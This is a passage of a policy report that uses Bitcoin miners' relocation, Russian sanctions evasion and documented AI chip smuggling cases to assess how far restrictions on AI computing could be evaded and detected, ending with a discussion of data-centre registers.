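Bitcoin mining continued in China after the ban. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), drawing on a Reuters investigation, gives two estimates of China's share of world hashrate in late 2025: 14% from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, and 15–20% from the analytics firm CryptoQuant. By June 2026 Hashrate Index's estimate had fallen to 12%, about 115 EH/s. That hashrate is nearly three times what the Cambridge centre recorded in China in January 2022, though newer machines use much less power for the same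 work.

Alexander Neumueller of the Cambridge centre estimated that the Bitcoin network was using 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, an average of 21.7 gigawatts (The Energy Mag, *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, 2026). If Chinese machines were as efficient as the rest, a 14% share would use about 3 gigawatts, enough to power thirty AI sites of 100 megawatts each.

The Chinese state could probably find 3 gigawatts of illegal load, but the reporting suggests that some officials aren't trying very hard. Miners told Reuters that they were using cheap power in Xinjiang and other energy-rich regions. A source at a machine maker said that indebted local governments had overbuilt data centres and had spare electricity and computing capacity. China also still allows companies to make and sell mining machines. Canaan, one of the largest makers, earned 30% of its revenue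 in China in 2024, up from 3% in 2022. (Canaan says that its activities comply with Chinese rules.) Enforcement in Xinjiang has since increased, and Philpot attributes some of the decline in 2026 to it.

In the terms used for AI, the miners who left China were practicing jurisdictional arbitrage, and those who stayed were practicing evasion. Canaan's accounts show that sales can reveal evasion when network data don't. A regulator checking whether mining had resumed could have learned more from who was buying the machines than from internet addresses.

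### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power, a border with China and an existing mining industry. Estecahandy, who spent three months there in 2023, interviewed a sales manager at a large mining company who had received dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners looking for somewhere to run their machines. Trucks brought machines across the border. Local dealers bought others from Chinese owners and quickly resold them.

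Kazakhstan's grid couldn't meet the extra demand. Power use normally grew by 1–2% a year. In November 2021 the vice minister of energy reported growth of about 8%, or 1,000–1,200 megawatts, and blamed it largely on unregistered miners, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*. A later statement from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan put growth at 6.1% nationally and 12% in the south. Most of the power stations are in the north, and the lines running south can't carry enough power to cover the shortfall there.

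Six regions of Kazakhstan had blackouts that autumn. Data Center Dynamics' *Cryptocurrency miners fled China for Kazakhstan, now they're causing power shortages* (2021) reports that after emergency shutdowns at three large power plants, the grid operator began rationing power to the 50 registered miners, who used about 600 megawatts. If the vice minister's figure was right, registered miners accounted for only about half of the new demand, and the operator could not ration the rest in the same way.

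Qazaq Green (2022) reports that the operator stopped all planned supply to miners for a week from 24 January 2022. On 25 January, southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan lost power for around twelve hours. Estecahandy sees the blackout as the result of months of overload, caused largely by mining. The timing suggests that registered miners, at least, were not the immediate trigger.

In February the police and energy ministry raided and shut 13 farms with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts. By mid-March the Financial Monitoring Agency had announced the closure of 106 farms. The owners of 55 had stopped voluntarily, and the agency judged the other 51 illegal because they ran on undeclared or stolen electricity. The agency said the closures had cut national consumption by 600 megawatt-hours a day. That equals only 25 megawatts of continuous load, which is hard to reconcile with the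 202 megawatts reported for the 13 farms shut in February, so one of the official figures may be wrong.

Estecahandy learned from interviews why so much mining had stayed out of sight. Some operators bribed power company employees. Investigators found one mining farm in a former textile factory, which paid a preferential electricity rate because it was officially making clothes. Its managers had allegedly spent about $3,000 on bribes to staff at the regional grid company and the local supplier. Two greenhouse businesses were selling spare power to undeclared miners. The owner of some small mining farms told Estecahandy that police ordered her to close after she had declared them and paid the tax. She said one officer laughed and told her they had found her because she had registered, and that undeclared farms she knew of kept operating.

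That is one person's account, but the same incentive would apply to any register of data centres. If officials use the register to decide whom to cut off first, operators who registered honestly will regret it.

Kazakhstan's law regulating mining took effect in April 2023. The country's share of world hashrate fell from 18% in August 2021 to 13% in January 2022 and, after years of electricity rationing and action against illegal operators, to under 2% by June 2026. Kazakhstan went from being a refuge for miners to cracking down on them in about eight months, much less time than it takes to build a large AI data centre.

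### Power theft in Malaysia

Malaysia, which had 4.6% of recorded hashrate in August 2021, does not ban mining, but some miners there don't pay for their electricity. In November 2025 the energy ministry told parliament that Tenaga Nasional, the main utility, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to illegal mining at 13,827 premises.

A thief typically takes power from the line before it reaches the customer's meter, so the bill looks normal. The utility can still detect the theft by metering the local substation and comparing the power leaving it with the total recorded by customers' meters on that line. Wires always lose a little power, but a large and steady gap means someone is taking it. Tenaga has installed substation meters to do this and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises. The meters narrow the search to a group of buildings, which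 inspectors then have to visit.

The losses come to about $80,000 per site. The typical site was probably much smaller than a megawatt, since running one megawatt for a year would cost $394,000 even at $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price in the Cambridge survey. Utilities can evidently find loads that small when the power is stolen, but this method can't detect a miner or AI developer who pays for the power. In that case there is no gap between the two meters, and the utility has no financial reason to ask what the machines are doing.

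### How well the comparison with AI holds

Moving was unusually cheap for miners. A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, works in a basic building and can stop whenever power runs short. The Cambridge centre estimates that a mine costs at most $1.2 million per megawatt. A data centre that houses other companies' AI chips costs about $9 million per megawatt, and one whose operator also owns the chips costs about $40 million. AI chips are as easy to ship as mining machines, but they need liquid cooling, fast networks and a very reliable power supply.

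Each mining machine also makes its own guesses, independently of the others, so a farm can be split among a hundred buildings without losing output. A student told Estecahandy about a party in an Almaty flat where two rooms were full of running processors. A large training run is harder to split up, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and slow links leave them idle. Developers have started to loosen this constraint. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, though the model was tiny compared with frontier models. Running a finished model is closer to mining, because a small group of chips can serve users independently of the rest.

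Bitcoin miners and AI developers both look for power, but its price matters much more to miners. The Cambridge centre estimates that miners earn $80–151 per megawatt-hour of electricity and pay $25–70 for it, so a small difference in price can decide where they go. Companies renting out AI chips earn $1,600–4,000 per megawatt-hour and pay $70–80, or at most 5% of revenue, so the cheapest grids are a poor guide to where AI developers would go.

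Bitcoin mining and AI already compete for the same sites. Philpot counts more than $70 billion in AI and related contracts announced by listed miners, and Core Scientific is providing about 500 megawatts for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. But only about 10% of the miners in the Cambridge centre's latest survey had given any power to AI, and Neumueller named capital cost as the biggest obstacle to converting.

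Mining hardware production is as concentrated as AI chip production, so having few suppliers doesn't by itself make AI chips harder to replace. Three manufacturers hold over 99% of the mining hardware market, and Bitmain alone has 82%. The law is different, however. The miners' suppliers were free to sell to anyone, and a Chinese owner could resell used machines to a dealer in Kazakhstan without asking a foreign government. Nvidia's best chips stay under American export rules when they are resold, so a developer who moves them is still subject to those rules.

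China's ban applied only to mining inside the country, so miners could escape it by moving their machines abroad. They had no Chinese customers to lose, because bitcoin sells for the same price everywhere. Few AI laws are that easy to escape, but a cap on training that covered only domestic data centres would be. The mining case is most informative about rules of that kind.

China may also have been content to see the miners go, because it wanted to save energy and protect its financial system, and mining machines in Texas didn't interfere with either goal. A government worried about a dangerous model would still be exposed to it if the developer trained it abroad. An AI law could therefore fail even if it caused no more relocation than a successful mining ban.

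Host states tolerated miners while they had power to spare. An AI data centre brings far more investment per megawatt, so governments would probably put up with more strain on the grid to keep one. But Kazakhstan shows the risk for any developer that relies on staying welcome through the two years of construction and the working life of the chips.

All this suggests that if one large country banned some kind of AI computing on its territory, work that runs on small groups of chips would start to reappear abroad within months, and some would continue at home wherever local officials had reason not to enforce the ban. The case is much weaker evidence that a developer could do the same with a frontier training run. Miners can use the 3 gigawatts still running in China even if it is spread across small sites, but a developer needs much of its capacity in one place, in a building that takes years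 to plan and power. A developer barred from training at home is more likely to rent space in an existing data centre abroad, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia, than to move its own chips there.

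## What sanctions evasion and chip smuggling show

Chinese Bitcoin miners could move their machines abroad openly because the ban applied only within China. Export controls and sanctions still apply to goods after they cross a border, so evaders have to hide something, usually the real buyer. Russia's trade since 2022 is the largest recent example, and AI chips reach China in much the same way.

### How controlled electronics reached Russia

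After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies prohibited most sales of chips and many other electronics to Russia, but the goods kept arriving. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, cites a US Senate report that found Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods needed for military production between January and October 2023. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, which tracks this trade, that was only about 10% below the level before full sanctions. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72% of them to the United States.

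Most of these goods travelled through a third country. A trading company in Turkey, the UAE or Hong Kong would buy them from a distributor, who might believe they were staying in that country, and then send them on to Russia. When governments closed one route, traders opened another. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods in March 2023, but by then China was taking over much of the trade. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment calculated that China supplied about 90% of Russia's imports of the most sensitive goods in 2023, up from 32% in 2021. Investigators may need years to build a case against a trading company, which its owners can replace in days by registering a new one.

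Russia paid heavily for export-controlled goods from China. In 2025 the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported that Chinese exporters' prices for these goods had risen by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024 when sold to Russia, compared with 9% when sold elsewhere. Exports of ball bearings to Russia grew by 76% in value but shrank by 13% in volume, so the average price about doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0).

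Trade figures in dollars therefore make the controls look weaker than they were. If prices had risen by 40% by 2023, the 10% fall in value would mean that Russia received about 36% fewer goods.

### Tankers that everyone could see

In December 2022 the G7 countries barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. Companies in those countries insured most of the world's tankers, but traders avoided the price cap by buying old tankers through newly formed companies and registering them in countries that supervise ships lightly, such as Gabon and the Cook Islands. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that this "shadow fleet" carried 4.1 million barrels a day in June 2024, about 70% of Russia's seaborne oil exports, and that Russia had spent around $10 billion on it.

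Analysts track tankers with satellites, transponder signals and port records, and each hull keeps the same identification number when its owner changes its name or flag. Governments therefore knew which ships were carrying sanctioned oil, but they generally had no right to stop a foreign vessel on the high seas. The fourth premise of the arbitrage argument is that a regulator cannot see the activity or cannot reach it. Here it held only because governments could not reach the ships.

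Sanctions on individual ships worked better. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned about 180 vessels, and the company that runs the main ports in China's Shandong province told those ports to turn away US-sanctioned tankers. Panama and Barbados began removing sanctioned tankers from their registers. Many owners then registered their ships elsewhere, including in The Gambia, which removed dozens of tankers in late 2025 over false certificates. The owners lost time and money at each step, but most of the oil still reached its buyers.

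### What made evasion more expensive

Banks proved easier to deter than traders. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that allowed the Treasury to cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system for handling payments connected with Russia's military industry, even if the bank didn't know what they were for. In the next quarter, Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower than a year earlier. China's exports of the most sensitive goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million in December 2023 to about $300 million in March 2024, according to Sher's figures. A large bank can't close and reopen under another name as a trading company can, and it would lose far more by being cut off than it earns in fees on one payment.

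The order was only partly effective, because traders found smaller banks and payment agents willing to take the risk for a commission. Chinese exports were also unusually high in December, so their fall probably overstates the order's effect.

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a list of 50 customs codes, the Common High Priority List, because bank staff can't be expected to know which microcontroller fits a cruise missile. Integrated circuits are in the top tier. A bank, distributor or customs officer can quickly check an invoice against the list. The check fails if the trader puts the wrong code on the invoice, as smugglers have done when trying to move AI servers through Malaysia.

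Transit countries also responded to pressure, because most valued access to Western markets more than the re-export trade. Turkey's ban is one example, and the United States has since put the same kind of pressure on Malaysia.

AI chips ought to be easier to control than the parts in Russian missiles, which are often cheap components that thousands of distributors stock. The world sells nearly a trillion chips a year, and Gerut notes that AI processors are a small percentage of them. Nvidia designs most of the restricted ones. But a server with eight AI chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars and fits on a pallet, so a single air shipment can be worth millions.

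Sanctions evasion and chip smuggling may also overlap. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of the companies says it has obtained chips from Malaysia. These claims are sales pitches and don't prove that the companies delivered any chips.

### Estimating how many chips reached China

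Nobody records smuggled chips, so researchers infer the total from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two separate estimates. The first uses indictments and investigative journalism to estimate how many chips were diverted from lawful supply chains outside China. The second uses evidence of resale inside China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors look openly for customers. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Both count only chips that physically entered China and leave out lawful offshore rental.

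To estimate diversion, Epoch AI starts with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then discounts each case for the chance that the allegation is false or exaggerated, or that the chips never reached China, and scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling.

A rough version of the calculation shows how this works. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, the Megaspeed case for 111,000 and all the others for about 30,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers were diverted, so take three quarters. It allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips were, so take half. Its general discount for the accuracy of reports is 80%. That gives

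(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000.

Epoch AI's middle assumption is that reporters and investigators detected a quarter of all diversion, which would put the true total at about 610,000. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

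The detection rate therefore matters more than anything else, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI bases its figure partly on a reasonable analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, whose detection rates are estimated at 25% and 33%. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than drug smuggling because a repeat offender who is caught leaves records of earlier deals.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by what each one sells. Epoch AI takes its ranges for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS): 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips, so

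75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips.

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such vendors, which raises the total to about 143,000. For 2025, it widens the range of vendors and allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one reseller handled about $400 million. The resale simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

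Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two simulations, giving the diversion estimate more weight. This produces a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale estimate, even though that estimate has less weight, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent. They may not be, since some of the servers on sale in 2025 could be the ones in the Super Micro indictment.

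At the median, smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total compute. At the upper end they would be more than half.

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, so comparing it with Epoch AI's total for all years would be misleading. ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS figure forward. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative |
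|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | As CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

For 2024, the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates are closer on the number of chips, at 169,000 and 136,000, than on computing power. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s rather than older A100s, which widens the gap in computing power. Epoch AI also built its resale model on the CNAS one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

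### Mirror trade statistics

A lawful shipment normally appears in official records twice, as an export in one country and an import in the other. Economists have long compared the two records, a method called mirror analysis, to look for smuggling and tax evasion. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied it to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

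Smuggling would produce this kind of gap if the sender mislabelled the servers in Malaysia and the buyer declared them correctly in China. The buyer had little reason to mislabel them, since the shipments broke American rules rather than Chinese ones. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. These may include chips that Epoch AI has already counted, so the two figures can't be added.

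Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, some of which have too little effect to matter here. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, but even a 10% difference would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion only to $0.66 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but this affects only the start and end of a two-year total.

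Indirect routes could matter far more. Customs offices generally record an import as coming from the country where the goods were made, while an exporter may know only the next destination. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who sends them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia, even if everyone reports honestly. The two countries may also classify the same machine differently, for example as a server in one and computer parts in the other. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures.

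Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Malaysia assembles ordinary servers, and until April 2025 a supplier could legally ship servers with H20 chips to China.

An analyst could test several of these explanations. If Hong Kong accounts for the gap, Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong should be unusually large, and Hong Kong's re-exports to mainland China should rise at about the same time. The price per unit can also help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, because an ordinary server costs thousands of dollars and one with eight advanced AI chips costs hundreds of thousands. Without these checks, the gap is a good reason to investigate but does not measure smuggling.

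The method is cheap and needs no access to any building, but it depends on honest declarations at one end of the trade. China has since restricted imports of the H20. If it restricted other Nvidia chips too, Chinese importers would also have a reason to mislabel them, and the gap could close while the smuggling continued.

### What exposed the known cases

Investigators and journalists found the main cases in different ways. Apart from the seizures and the university purchases, the table describes allegations.

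| Case | Scale | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 chips | An anonymous tip |
| Attempted purchase through Thailand | 750 servers, never delivered | A company's compliance checks |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | 102 servers | Customs inspections |
| Chinese universities | 56 chips | Chinese government records |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers | Unclear; BIS stopped shipments before the indictment |
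| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips apparently missing | A US inquiry, then journalists comparing imports with inventories |

**Aperia.** The Singapore Police Force (2026) accuses three people of falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that companies in the Aperia group would be the end users of servers bought between November 2023 and February 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the charge is fraud against the suppliers. Lying to them about the buyer is an offence under Singaporean law, even though American rules created the reason to do it. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the investigation began with an anonymous tip.

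American prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three people used a false buyer in Thailand to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, for $170 million. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the deal and that a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. The group's messages then became evidence. A lawyer for one of the three declined to comment, and the other two did not respond or could not be reached. Supplier checks worked in this case, but a buyer refused by one company can try another with weaker checks.

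According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that by March 2025 the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia introduced its permit rule under the Strategic Trade Act. The rule covers transit as well as exports and transshipment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025). This gave Malaysian officers a clear legal basis for acting on chips that were only changing planes. Malaysia still requires no licence to import the chips.

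On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting goods in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian country. They were worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, officers found 30 more in the same zone, declared as electric components and worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). Customs believes one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

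If each server held eight chips, the two seizures captured 816 chips, about 0.3% of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved to China in 2025. Seizures can still lead to much larger discoveries, because the freight company has invoices for earlier shipments. In both cases, customs called in the Malaysian firm that had handled the servers.

**University purchases.** C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, about $30,000 a chip, usually as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023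 and 2025.

Both figures are much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents and covered only six months of government records. The study is better evidence of who ends up with the chips than of how many there are. It also depends on records that Chinese institutions could stop publishing.

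### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and prosecutors charged him and two others with conspiring to break export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which began an internal investigation.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. Reuters' *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China* gives $2.5 billion as the value shipped to China. Epoch AI reads the indictment more narrowly, finding an explicit claim that $510 million of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025. The indictment also says, less precisely, that most of the servers the intermediary ordered for the defendants went there, which Epoch AI takes to mean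 at least half of the total. The indictment does not name the intermediary. SiamAI, a Thai company that has faced allegations of diverting Super Micro servers, says it has not exported AI servers to China and follows American export rules.

The servers' supposed owner allegedly had neither the space to store them nor the means to use them. A supplier or regulator could have discovered this by comparing the orders with the buyer's data centre capacity. But according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Dummy equipment can fool an inspector who counts machines without checking that they are real and working, which is one argument for location verification.

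BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public. What first made the agency suspicious is less clear. If the allegations are true, the scheme grew to account for half the computing power in Epoch AI's list before anyone stopped it.

### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips when it inventoried the servers at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's list.

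Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with the law in every relevant country, including American export controls. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had inspected the data centres several times, found all the chips on site and seen no evidence of diversion. Thairath reports that Bloomberg itself found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. The missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site the inventory left out, and the totals for imports and installed servers may not cover the same dates. Without Megaspeed, the total in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents.

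Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. Nvidia says the company has no Chinese shareholders, while C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. That is a weaker claim than Chinese ownership, but it is harder for a supplier to rule out.

American and Singaporean officials opened separate investigations into Megaspeed. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) reports that the American investigation began in 2024 and that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Officials from the two countries carried out a joint site check the following month. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation in February 2025, without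 a foreign request, to look for false declarations in the purchase of servers.

In November 2026 Singapore said it had found insufficient evidence of such offences against Alice Huang, the company's former head. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the authorities cited the limited information they had received from abroad. Singapore barred her from re-entering because she had given police inaccurate information, and the ban is not a finding that she diverted chips. The police were still investigating Megaspeed and six people. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the company's response.

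Malaysia, which hosts Megaspeed's servers, has been less definite. Its trade minister said on 10 November that the company's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said that no company had been cleared and that it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that any had. By 19 November a deputy minister was describing a wider review of AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

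The evidence needed to settle the case is spread across three countries. Nvidia's sales records are in the United States, the company is in Singapore and the machines are in Malaysia. Singapore says it received only limited help from the United States, even though the two had inspected a site together. An AI regulator following a developer across borders would face the same problem, and the developer might also have broken no law in the country that holds the records.

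### Whether the penalties are large enough

Smuggled AI chips seem to carry a mark-up similar to the one Russia pays. Epoch AI suggests that chips resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese developer with a fixed budget would get half to two thirds as many chips as it could buy lawfully. Nvidia also refuses to support or repair diverted systems, which matters more as systems grow larger and more complex.

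For large transactions, American law caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the goods. In February 2026 BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on the toolmaker Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China, exactly that ratio. Suppose a smuggler's mark-up is *m* times the purchase price, the chance of being penalised is *p*, and the penalty is twice the purchase price. Smuggling then pays on average if

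(1 − *p*)*m* > 2*p*, or *p* < *m* ÷ (*m* + 2).

The penalty deters only if the chance of receiving it is above 20% with a 50% mark-up, or above 33% with a 100% mark-up. Epoch AI's middle estimate for detection, 25%, lies between these thresholds, but detection often doesn't lead to a penalty, particularly if the seller is in a country that won't extradite. The calculation leaves out prison sentences, which can be up to 20 years and probably deter an American executive more than a broker in Shenzhen.

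BIS has asked for 1,077 positions in the 2027 financial year, which would double its workforce for export controls. More staff should raise the chance of detection, but most cases take years to develop, according to David Rybicki, a lawyer quoted by Gerut. A developer can train a model on smuggled chips in a few months, so an indictment two years later may stop the supplier without affecting that model.

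## Registers and reports of data centres

Tips, customs checks or journalists' work revealed most of the smuggling cases, often long after the chips had moved. A government can also require data centre operators to declare what they run. Several already do, though usually to learn about electricity use.

### Correctness and completeness

A reporting duty gives a regulator a list of declared sites. The regulator then has to check that the entries are true (correctness) and that no sites are missing (completeness). The terms come from nuclear inspection. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency learned that Iraq had been running a secret uranium enrichment programme, although its declared facilities had passed inspection.

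Inspectors can check whether a register entry is correct by visiting the site, counting the machines and reading the meter. They can't tell from these visits whether the register is complete, because an undeclared site has no entry to check. Checking for undeclared sites takes outside evidence, such as customs records, electricity sales or satellite images.

With a second list, a regulator can estimate how much is missing. Suppose a register contains 900 sites, and a separate search finds 200, of which 150 are on the register. The register then seems to cover 150 ÷ 200 = 75% of all sites, so the true total would be about

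900 ÷ 0.75 = 1,200,

and 300 sites would be missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that unregistered sites are as likely as registered ones to turn up in the search. An operator who hides from the register will probably try to avoid the search too, so the real number of missing sites is likely to be higher.

National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal a single large site. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) estimates that American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 0.9 terawatt-hours, or 0.5% of that, which is probably well within the estimate's margin of error.

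*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very strict treaty that would cap the size of training runs worldwide. To find existing chips, its members would use supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, intelligence gathering, inspections and whistleblowers as well as mandatory reporting.

### The EU database

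The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the threshold is about 49 servers, or 392 H100s. In a year at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 10^25 operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The scheme therefore covers nearly every site that could train such a model alone within a year, although newer chips do more work per kilowatt. The underlying energy directive exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection.

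Operators must report who owns and runs the site, which municipality it is in and when it opened. They also report its floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat and data traffic. They report server performance too, but the measure uses a rating designed for ordinary processors, so it is a poor guide to AI chips. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have or who their customers are. Many data centres offer colocation, in which customers install their own servers in a rented hall. The regulation lets the operators of these sites collect their customers' figures through an anonymous internal system.

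The reports also arrive late. Each covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 May, so a data centre that opened in January 2026 doesn't have to report until May 2027. A developer could finish several training runs in that time.

Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that only a minority of data centres submitted figures in the first round, due in September 2024, and that some member states sent nothing. The regulation had been in force for only about three months by then. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, had asked the Commission that January to limit the first reports to a shorter list of indicators, citing legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. The final text let operators leave out some indicators in the first round if they had technical reasons.

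Low compliance makes a register much less useful for finding concealed data centres. Suppose there are 1,000 sites with honest operators and 10 that are deliberately concealed. If 60% of the honest operators' sites go unreported, 610 sites are missing from the register and fewer than 2% of those are concealed. If only 2% go unreported, 30 are missing and a third of those are concealed. Following up on overdue reports would improve detection more than adding almost any question to the form.

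The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by outside consultants, checks how complete reporting is by comparing the number of reports from each country with an estimate of how many data centres the country has. One source for these estimates was Data Center Map, a commercial directory whose listings come mainly from operators. This comparison works for finding operators who forgot to file, but it is much weaker against an operator who wants to stay unknown and can leave a site out of both the reports and the directory.

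The first reports also contained obvious errors. Some operators reported that their computing equipment used more electricity than the whole building, according to Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the organisations behind the assessment. The database can catch this mistake automatically by dividing total energy by computing energy, a ratio known as power usage effectiveness, which cannot be below 1. A site that reports 8 gigawatt-hours in total and 10 for its computers, for example, has a ratio of 0.8. But this check would not catch an operator that deliberately reported false but consistent figures.

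The Commission can see every entry, while national governments can see only those from their own territory. Both must keep information about individual sites confidential, and the public sees only totals and averages by country and for the EU. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the institution that supervises general-purpose models already holds a partial list of European data centres. It is less clear whether the AI Office may use this list, since the regulation requires the data for rating sustainability. As its next step, the European Commission (2026) has drafted a labelling scheme, which is also meant to rate sustainability.

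### The American cluster threshold

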